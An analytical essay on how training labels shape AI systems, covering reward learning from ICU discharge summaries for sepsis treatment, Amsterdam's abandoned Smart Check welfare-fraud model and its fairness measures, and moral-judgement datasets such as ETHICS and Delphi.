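A reward for survival is the same for a patient who leaves hospital healthy and one who leaves for a hospice. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better label from the summaries that doctors write when a hospital stay ends. They used a language model to score the summaries for 25,370 intensive care stays from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, 3 is for survival with severe lasting harm or a move to hospice care, and 4 and 5 are for better recoveries. On 150 summaries, the model agreed with three clinicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

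The researchers then trained a reward model on pairs of patients with different scores. It assigns a number r(s, a) to each state and action, and a stay's total R is the sum of these numbers. The probability that stay i is better than stay j is

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

Training makes the totals higher for stays with higher scores, and widens the gap when the scores differ more. This gives the system a reward at every step, whereas survival gives it only one at the end. The step rewards are still inferences, because the summary's score covers the whole stay and does not show which dose helped.

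Tan and colleagues compared the new policy with policies trained on other rewards by measuring how far doctors' doses departed from each one. Each standard deviation of departure from the new policy was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, a stronger association than for the other policies. Departure from the new policy was associated with mortality about as strongly as departure from a policy trained on survival alone. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, although the associations were weaker.

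These are associations in old records, as the researchers say, and they have the same weakness as the AI Clinician's original result. The new policy tends to recommend less treatment, so doctors will depart from it most for patients who need a lot of drugs and fluids. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, but not for how much they worsened later. The label also relies on a summary that doctors write after they know how the patient fared. A good outcome may influence how they describe the treatment, as it influenced people who rated a surgeon's decision after reading how the operation went.

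Broader measures of recovery can also reintroduce the problem of missing outcomes. For example, patients who feel worse may skip a quality-of-life questionnaire, so the remaining answers make recovery look better than it was. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) estimates such missing rewards from the patient's next recorded condition. The method assumes that, among patients with the same current condition, treatment and true reward, the next condition is unrelated to whether the reward was recorded.

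### Tests on patients

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that trained reinforcement learning systems on existing healthcare records. Only three tested their systems prospectively on patients. Two more used simulators, and the other 45 relied entirely on old records. The review cites none of the three patient studies as sepsis research, and one of them concerned insulin for diabetes.

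Researchers have shown prescribers the AI Clinician's advice in an experiment with 24 patient scenarios. This can measure whether the advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether patients do better. Pei and colleagues say their system needs prospective evaluation before any clinical use. Tan and colleagues suggest starting with silent deployment, in which a system runs on live data while doctors treat patients without seeing its recommendations. A silent test would show whether measurements reach the system in time and how often its recommendations differ from doctors' decisions. Patients would still receive the doses their doctors chose, so researchers would need a randomised trial to learn whether the system's doses save more lives.

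## Amsterdam's welfare applications: past caseworker judgements used as the truth

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, which would screen every new welfare application and pick out those that enforcement staff should investigate. The city trained the model on caseworkers' past judgements about which applications deserved an investigation. Whether an application deserved one is harder to establish than whether a sepsis patient survived, because it depends on what an official finds suspicious.

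Dutch authorities had a poor record with similar tools. From 2004, according to the trade union FNV, 158 municipalities used a scorecard that graded welfare applicants by their supposed susceptibility to fraud. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes a worse case, in which the national government used an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed.

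### What "investigation worthy" meant

A caseworker reads each application and can pass it to the enforcement department. Investigators there can request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, sometimes unannounced. They may recommend a rejection or a lower benefit, or just ask the applicant to correct the paperwork. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

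Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first reading. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. An application that scored above 0.56 counted as "investigation worthy".

The developers took their labels from 3,400 past investigations by city employees. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the journalists' audit, notes that the city admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, staff may look further into an application when its information is incomplete or ambiguous. Two employees can easily disagree about how much ambiguity justifies a further look, which may be why the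 labelling was subjective.

The standard for what deserves investigation can also change with policy. National law treats every failure to report required information as fraud. In a 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the Gemeente Amsterdam said it would distinguish more sharply between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes. Old records may therefore label an honest mistake as worth investigating when the city would now treat it more leniently.

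The records also had the same gap as the bail files, with no findings about the applicants whom caseworkers had approved without investigating. Until 2007, the department visited every applicant at home, which would at least have produced a finding for everyone.

### Half of the records, 7% of the people

More than half of the training records had the label "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a system's training data and the cases it is used on.

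Suppose a model flags 50% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that do not. Both rates are within the range of the first model's published results. The table shows the results of using this model on 1,000 applications as the share that deserves investigation changes.

| | Half deserve investigation | 7% deserve investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged correctly | 250 | 35 |
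| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 279 |
| All flagged | 400 | 314 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 38% | 89% |

For the same reason, the scores are too high to read as probabilities. In data where half of the cases are worth investigating, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance, or odds of 1.27 to 1. If the rate is 7%, multiplying those odds by 0.07/0.93 gives about 0.1 to 1, or a 9% chance. To flag only people with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94.

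This calculation could be wrong in either direction. The 7% is the share of people caseworkers flagged, but more than half of investigations found nothing, so the share with a real problem may have been below 3.5%. That would make false alarms even more common. On the other hand, everyone in the training data had looked suspicious to a caseworker. Ordinary applicants may be easier to clear, so the model might wrongly flag fewer than 30% of them.

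### The first model and four ways to count its mistakes

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Specialists then re-investigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a sensible way to measure false alarms before they could hurt anyone, but it could not reveal the problems the model had missed.

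The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before introducing such a model. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, but they were less biased than the model overall.

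"Wrongly flagged more often" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model.

| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged people / everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people / everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people / everyone who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
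| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people / everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants by the last, because its flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken.

Both results follow from how often each group had the label. The published rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this sample were investigation worthy, compared with 60% of the others. If p is that share, FDR the false discovery rate, and TPR the share of investigation-worthy applications that the model flags, the false positive rate is

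FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR

The first factor is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the model had the same false discovery rate in both groups and caught the same share of investigation-worthy applications, among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants would be 1.67 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. Adjusting the model cannot equalise all three quantities while p differs, unless the model raises no false alarms or catches no investigation-worthy applications. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict when it argues that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

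The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which spreads the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It argued that the false discovery rate was more about efficiency than about the effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share was also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because the city only had to check flagged applications and didn't need to know how many of the unflagged ones were in order.

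All four measures except the flag rate are calculated by treating the employees' labels as the truth. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants in the published figures, the model flagged 530, and 354 of these flags were correct according to the labels. If employees had been too suspicious in 50 of those 354 cases, the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would be 43%, higher than the 39.6% for Dutch applicants, and that measure too would show bias against non-Dutch applicants. An audit that treats the same employees' judgements as the truth cannot detect such an error, just as comparing predicted with actual costs could not reveal that Black patients' spending understated their needs.

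### Changing the weight of past records

The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training records. Among applicants who warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among those who did not, it did the reverse. An invented example with 200 records shows one way to choose such weights.

| Nationality | Investigation worthy | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
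|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Yes | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western | No | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | Yes | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | No | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After weighting, half of each group has the label, so the model gains less from learning traits that mainly indicate nationality. But the weights don't identify which labels were wrong. Reweighting undoes some of the employees' error if they had been too quick to suspect non-Western applicants, but introduces a new error if the groups really did differ.

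On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be flagged wrongly, and that gap widened too. The city had corrected only for nationality and did not examine whether applicants had children.

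Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. One can always divide people into smaller groups, but each group soon has too few records to test.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in 2023. The pilot lasted from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the Algorithm Register. This time a flag could lead to an investigation, but only if an enforcement employee agreed that the application was worth investigating. A second employee would then investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

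The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better than they were at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. It was also biased in the opposite direction from the first model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The increase in investigations was to be expected, since the threshold was set on data where half of the cases were investigation worthy. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. However, a higher threshold would not have explained the bias.

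Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The weights may have overcorrected, because they compensated for a gap between groups that was measured only among people employees had already chosen to investigate. That gap may be smaller among ordinary applicants. Employees may also have judged live cases by a different standard from the one used in the old files.

Chance could also account for some of it. Suppose 800 men and 800 women apply, and a model wrongly flags 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. Women are then 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference is a little under two standard errors, so a model that is equally likely to wrongly flag men and women could produce it fairly often.

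Openresearch.amsterdam's account of the project is more favourable. It reports that the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. It gives no figures, so the journalists' account, which is based on counts that the city supplied, is better evidence on performance. "Inconclusive" may well be the more accurate description of the findings on bias.

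The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. But according to the Pulitzer Center story, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, part of the apparent change in performance could be due to a change in who was applying.

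### Why the city stopped, and who objected

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. Paul de Koning, the project's manager, said that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found a pilot with enormous bias very difficult to justify. The council backed his decision on 17 April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

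The people the model would have screened had objected long before. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, first heard about the plan in late 2021. The team dropped age and other variables in response to its criticism. But in March 2022 the council concluded that the experiment infringed citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate.

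Neither this objection nor de Zwart's main one depends on whether the model is biased. He questions whether a government may use records of past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. In November 2023, he also argued that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Amnesty International (2023) considers it practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination.

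Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it also meant choosing to go back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials. They make a strong case against treating the old process as neutral, but a weaker one for Smart Check, which in the pilot did no better than the caseworkers and sent more people to investigators. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always said so.

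### What an investigation did to the person

Smart Check's label described the application and left out the effects of an investigation on the applicant, who might have waited longer for much-needed money, had an unannounced home visit or given up on the claim. Lighthouse Reports describes such investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising. A request for one bank statement and a search of someone's home each count as one false positive. Equalising the number of false positives between groups therefore equalises the harm only if investigators treat both groups alike.

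Leaving an application uninvestigated can also hurt people. Someone who receives money in error may have to repay it, and the city said it built the model partly to prevent such debts. To weigh the two harms, a system would need records of delays, distress and debts among both investigated and uninvestigated applicants. Amsterdam's model could learn from its records only which applicants employees would have considered worth investigating.

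The city collects some evidence of how people experience the process. According to the municipality's 2024 letter, it asks applicants whether staff treated them with respect and whether they trust the city. The answers are anonymous, so nobody can link them to a decision record. Rejected applicants also gave much lower scores, which may reflect the rejection as much as how staff behaved. Complaints provide even less evidence. The city received 301 complaints from 2021 to 2023 about how its work and income services, including welfare, treated people, and since 2020 it has registered only four complaints whose subject line mentions discrimination.

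### What outsiders could check

Amsterdam was unusually open, immediately releasing its code and documentation when Lighthouse Reports filed a public records request in January 2023. But the GDPR, the European data-protection law, barred the city from sharing individual applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals.

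These totals covered the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting, for groups defined by a single trait, such as gender, citizenship or parenthood. The journalists used them to uncover the bias against parents, which the city's documents had not mentioned. With only these totals, they could not test de Zwart's concern about combinations of traits or reread individual files to judge whether the employees' labels were reasonable.

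The arrangement also required them to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding error. These problems did not change the main conclusions. Small differences between groups were already uncertain because the pilot was small, and these problems make them less reliable still.

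Privacy protection can also limit a city's own audits. Amsterdam does not ask welfare applicants about their religion or origin, to keep this information from influencing decisions, so it cannot directly check whether its decisions differ by religion.

### After Smart Check

Amsterdam has given up using AI to evaluate welfare applicants, as Bodaar emphatically confirmed in March 2025. But since July 2025 it has used an algorithm to identify requests for municipal tax relief that qualify, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, and an employee makes the final decision. De Zwart had suggested going further and building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. A tool for finding people to help can still miss some of them, but being flagged by it does not expose anyone to a fraud investigation.

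The city also changed who has to approve risky systems. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office, the city executive accepted that it, rather than staff, should decide whether an algorithm is fair enough to use. It also agreed that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. The city promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

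Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, reviewed the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and found that their impact assessments were sometimes missing or too narrow. Registration of algorithms is voluntary, and Breda had registered none, although it had used data without a legal basis to search for fraud in poor neighbourhoods. Utrecht's audit office found that city staff do not always follow the city's rules for algorithms (Rekenkamer Utrecht, *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'*, 2025). *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent tests of systems in use are still scarce across the public sector.

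The judgements that a future model would learn from are changing. A revision of the Dutch welfare law gives caseworkers more room to consider an applicant's circumstances, according to the Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, the national labour inspectorate. In 2025 the inspectorate interviewed staff in nine municipalities about how they use their discretion. More discretion may well lead to better decisions for applicants, but it also makes it harder to treat old and new decisions as examples of the same label.

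In its 2024 letter, the municipality announced a pilot in which enforcement staff will check some people at random, as well as those who arouse suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. This is the most useful change for improving the records. Random checks would supply findings about the ordinary applicants missing from Smart Check's training data, although employees would still have to judge what they found.

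Random checks would also burden the people checked. If 3% of cases have a problem, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 and put about 970 people with no problem through a check. Even with 1,000 checks, if the city compared two groups of 500 people and found problems in 3% of one and 4.5% of the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

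## Collections of moral judgements: labels from annotators who never saw the consequences

Amsterdam's employees judged real applications, and an investigator could check their suspicions against a bank statement. Researchers who want to teach a system about right and wrong in general have mostly used short written situations, which are easier to obtain and often invented. They ask annotators whether the behaviour in each situation is acceptable. The text stands in for both the circumstances x and the decision a, and the annotator's verdict becomes the label.

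Labelling written scenarios avoids some of the problems with real records. Annotators can judge both what a character did and what the character could have done instead, so every option can have a label. There is also no decision-maker whose private reasons could distort the comparison. But most of these situations never happened, so they had no consequences, and the label records only what an annotator thought of the text.

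### ETHICS and the choice to keep only clear cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the situations for pay on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. In one part, a narrator describes an action and the model predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done it. In other parts, the model predicts whether an excuse is reasonable, whether someone deserves a reward, which character trait an action shows, or which of two experiences is more pleasant.

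The ETHICS researchers deliberately left out moral dilemmas and avoided topics such as mercy killing. For most parts of the dataset, they had five more workers relabel each example and kept it only if at least four agreed. They also took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. ETHICS labels breaking into a building as wrong, even though a firefighter may have to do it.

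Examples on which 95% of voters agree are useful for testing a model, because a model that contradicts those voters is probably wrong about what people think. But a system trained on such examples learns little about the hard cases that judges, doctors and caseworkers need help with.

The four-out-of-five rule is also weaker than it looks. If a share p of all workers would call an action wrong, the chance that at least four of five randomly chosen workers agree, in either direction, is

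p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5(1 − p)⁴p

An example about an action that divides people evenly would have a 37.5% chance of passing as unambiguous, and it would be equally likely to get the label "wrong" or the opposite label. Probably few of the examples were that divisive, since the workers were told to write clear ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 Reddit stories on which voters had split almost evenly, to see whether models could detect disagreement. The three models they tested, all now long out of date, did this poorly. The best gave a less confident prediction for a contested story than for a clear one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

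Annotators in India later relabelled the short stories, and their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many mismatches. The match rate is weak evidence that people in different countries agree on moral judgements, because the examples had already passed a filter for agreement.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online and let anyone ask it for a moral judgement. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues had trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a corpus of 1.7 million judgements from four existing datasets, including the short stories in ETHICS. They later published a full evaluation, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

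People gave fewer opinions than that number suggests, because the researchers created extra examples by rewording existing ones. For instance, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a false statement that it is rude. The original annotators were mainly educated white Americans.

Delphi's verdicts matched the annotators' labels on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Much of that lead probably comes from training on the same corpus, which taught Delphi how these annotators label things. GPT-3, an older model, rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some labelled examples.

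Delphi could adjust its verdicts to context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It was less reliable with situations unlike those in its training data. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labelled spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children okay and spending $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to its website also easily got racist and sexist verdicts, and within days the site carried a disclaimer.

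Jiang and colleagues measured this bias with 8,094 statements that combine a human right with a group of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about groups such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the overall rate was only 0.2%. Some of the disagreements may therefore reflect the fact that many poor people lack rights in practice, rather than prejudice about what rights they ought to have. After the researchers expanded the training data with corrected answers to visitors' questions, the overall rate fell to 0.7%, and the rate for the "should have" statements fell to 0.1%. They still say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's daily decisions.

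### Dilemmas in newer datasets

Some newer datasets include the hard cases that ETHICS excluded. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, each involving several conflicting values. According to the paper, earlier collections such as DailyDilemmas (2025) contain only one conflict per question. In one example, a pesticide dealer's products have polluted rivers and poisoned villagers, and the government will ban the products within three months. The dealer wants to switch to safer methods, but farmers resist, the dealer's father objects, and other dealers threaten a boycott.

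Language models drafted the dilemmas and four possible actions for each, and annotators revised them. The annotators also listed about 13 points that a good justification of each action might mention, of which about three concern its consequences. The model under test answers in its own words. Two other language models then match the answer to the listed actions and check how many of the points it covers:

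score = points covered / points listed × 100

This rewards a model for thinking about consequences, which a label of "wrong" or "not wrong" cannot do. But annotators thought of the consequences themselves, and a model can earn points with a long answer that lists everything that might happen without estimating how likely any of it is.

### The same rule, judged in two ways

Annotators' labels also depend on what they are asked. Many rules depend on facts, so a developer might ask annotators only whether those facts are present and let a computer apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this gives the same labels as asking people directly whether someone broke the rule. They invented four sets of rules and collected 2,000 images or comments for each.

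| Code | Material | Any one of these breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on clothes; short shorts or skirt |
| School meals | Photos of food | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in flats | Photos of dogs | Large; poorly groomed; looks aggressive |
| Online forum | Written comments | Negative about race, religion or similar traits; threatening; obscene |

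One group of Mechanical Turk workers said whether each item had each of the three features, without seeing the rule. If a worker ticked any feature, the researchers counted this as a violation. The other group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their decision. Twenty people in each group labelled every item.

On average, the share of labels that counted as violations was higher among the workers who only described features, by up to 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. They differed significantly on 63% of the meals on which members of the first group had disagreed with one another.

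Part of this gap could come from combining three answers. If 20% of workers tick each of three features independently, 49% will tick at least one, so a rule based on three doubtful facts can produce many violations. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because workers who knew the rule were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features.

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. They told a third group what the features were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, but that group's labels still differed from the direct judgements. Asking for the verdict after the features made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it broke it.

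The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Calling a skirt a violation could get its wearer into trouble, whereas calling it short only describes it. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, people consider effects on others when they judge, and labels based on a checklist of facts leave that consideration out.

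The researchers trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested them all on direct judgements of violation. The models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations than those trained on direct judgements. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training on direct judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model without changing the labels.

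These gaps may be larger than in ordinary use, because the researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. They also treated direct judgements as correct, so their test shows that the two labels are not interchangeable but cannot establish which is fairer. The practical lesson is to ask annotators the question the system will be used to answer. If Amsterdam had asked staff only whether an application was incomplete, it might well have got more positive labels than by asking whether it deserved an investigation.

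### An annotator who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100

People can also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets of the kind that developers use for RLHF. People used long numerical scales to score chatbot answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms (2026). One PRISM annotator saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a friendly offer of help three times, and scored the replies 10, 50 and 100.

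The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same annotator, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. They also argue that inconsistency is normal for individual annotators, since the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. But the much lower overall rate implies that annotators with many pairs were more consistent, so the 56% depends heavily on people with only a few pairs.

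In 44 cases, a PRISM annotator had given inconsistent scores to exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by the likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The greeting |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
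| A real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A chatbot's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers infer that many ratings do not measure values at all, so developers should check for this before working out how to combine them. The idea comes from survey research, where people often answer questions they have no view on. The causes in the table are the researchers' interpretation, though, and someone who gives the same greeting three different scores may simply not be paying attention. The researchers reply that inconsistency also appears among annotators who pass attention checks.

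PluriHarms annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the others did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The inconsistency is probably not random noise, because removing random noise should not move the average so far in one direction.

Part of this may simply reflect how annotators use the scale. An annotator who gives almost everything 95 is both severe and consistent, while one who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore remove people with moderate views as well as people with no views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better models.

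### What a majority vote hides

Other researchers see differences between annotators as information worth keeping. In an invented example, 100 annotators read about a woman who moves her father, who has dementia, into a care home against his wishes, and then say whether this was wrong.

| Annotators | People | Say it was wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cared for a relative | 60 | 48 | 80% |
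| Have cared for a relative | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 56 | 56% |

A majority vote labels the act "wrong", the same label it gives an act that all 100 annotators condemn. The label also depends on who signs up. If 40 of the 100 had never been carers and 60 had, and each group's views stayed the same, only 44 would say the act was wrong and the label would flip.

Keeping every annotator's answer preserves the split. Suppose a model gives probability q that an annotator will say "wrong", and a share s of annotators do say so. Training on all their answers minimises

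−[s log(q) + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

This is lowest when q = s, so the model learns to predict 56%. Training on the majority label instead pushes q towards 100%. Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this problem by training on all 20 individual labels for each item. But a forecast of 56% still doesn't show that carers and other people see the case differently, so the dataset also has to record who gave each answer.

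The total alone doesn't show whether the disagreement is stable or comes from the instability that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. If nobody had a real opinion and each annotator said "wrong" with a 56% chance, the total would look much the same. If everyone were asked again, people with firm views would repeat their answers, while people answering at random would repeat them only 0.56² + 0.44² = 51% of the time. Collecting some repeated answers is therefore worthwhile, because developers need them to decide whether to keep a split or treat it as noise.

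A system can also try to explain why people disagree. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had GPT-4 list values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations, most of which they drew from questions that visitors had asked Delphi. For a lie that spares a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's wellbeing counts in favour. A smaller model, Kaleido, then learned to produce such lists and to estimate how relevant each value v is to an action a, R(v | a), and how far it supports the action, V(v | a). The overall verdict is the sum

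V(a) = Σ R(v | a) × V(v | a)

A user can see which values led to the verdict and set any value's weight to zero. When Kaleido's probabilities were spread more evenly over the possible verdicts, people were more likely to find the situation ambiguous or controversial, although nobody had trained the model to predict this.

However, GPT-4 wrote the lists, not people who disagreed. All three annotators approved 91% of the entries, and a survey of 613 Americans from varied backgrounds found no significant differences between groups. But approving a plausible list is easier than noticing what is missing from it. Kaleido's relevance scores also correlated at only about 0.3 with the share of people who thought a value relevant. Sorensen and colleagues argue well against discarding disagreement, but their lists are weaker evidence of what people value than people's own answers would be.

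### Judgements that change over centuries

Even a unanimous and stable judgement can change within a few generations. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *ProgressGym* that training AI systems on today's judgements could help entrench today's moral mistakes, because the systems influence their users. A panel of annotators in a society that accepted slavery could have labelled it acceptable with 95% agreement, especially if none of them were enslaved.

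To study such change, they collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and trained two language models on the texts from each of nine centuries, to stand in for people of the time. They gave each model a questionnaire, converted its answers into 19 numbers that describe its values, and measured how close one set of values was to another. They also proposed three tasks for a training method: keeping up with values as they change, predicting the values of later centuries, and avoiding a loop in which people and an AI system reinforce each other's current views.

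This is one of the few attempts to include time in such data, but the historical evidence is thin. About two thirds of the text, by length, comes from a collection of legal documents, and almost all of it is in English. The researchers started from Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so their thirteenth-century model may well reflect some modern views. The prediction task gives credit for resembling later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. Judging whether a change was an improvement requires some other standard, and its effects on people's lives would be an obvious one.

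### Whether a verdict can stand in for an effect

In many everyday situations, annotators' moral judgements can probably stand in for data on consequences. Nobody needs follow-up data to know that kicking a dog hurts it, and common moral rules may summarise a lot of past experience of what harms people. Disapproval also matters in itself, because a system that ignores it will offend people and lose their trust.

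ETHICS comes closest to measuring effects on people in its section on pleasant experiences. Workers ranked situations by how pleasant a typical American would find them, and models learned to score situations from these rankings, much as the sepsis reward model learned from pairs of hospital stays. One model scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. A better model would avoid that error, but it would still be learning how workers imagined someone else would feel.

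Some datasets include consequences, but those are invented too. *AI for identifying social norm violation* describes Moral Stories, one of the sources for Delphi's corpus, in which every action comes with a written result. In one story, a biologist called Sally takes a job with a fertiliser company, and the writer has the fertiliser pollute the land. When Jiang and colleagues prepared these stories for Delphi, they used the actions, situations and intentions but not the consequences.

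Annotators also have very little information. ETHICS assumes that a story contains everything relevant to the verdict, and many of its stories are one or two sentences long. The specialists who estimated whether cardiac arrest patients could have recovered often disagreed, even with brain scans and full histories. A crowdworker who reads one sentence about a stranger is much less able to predict what will happen to that person.

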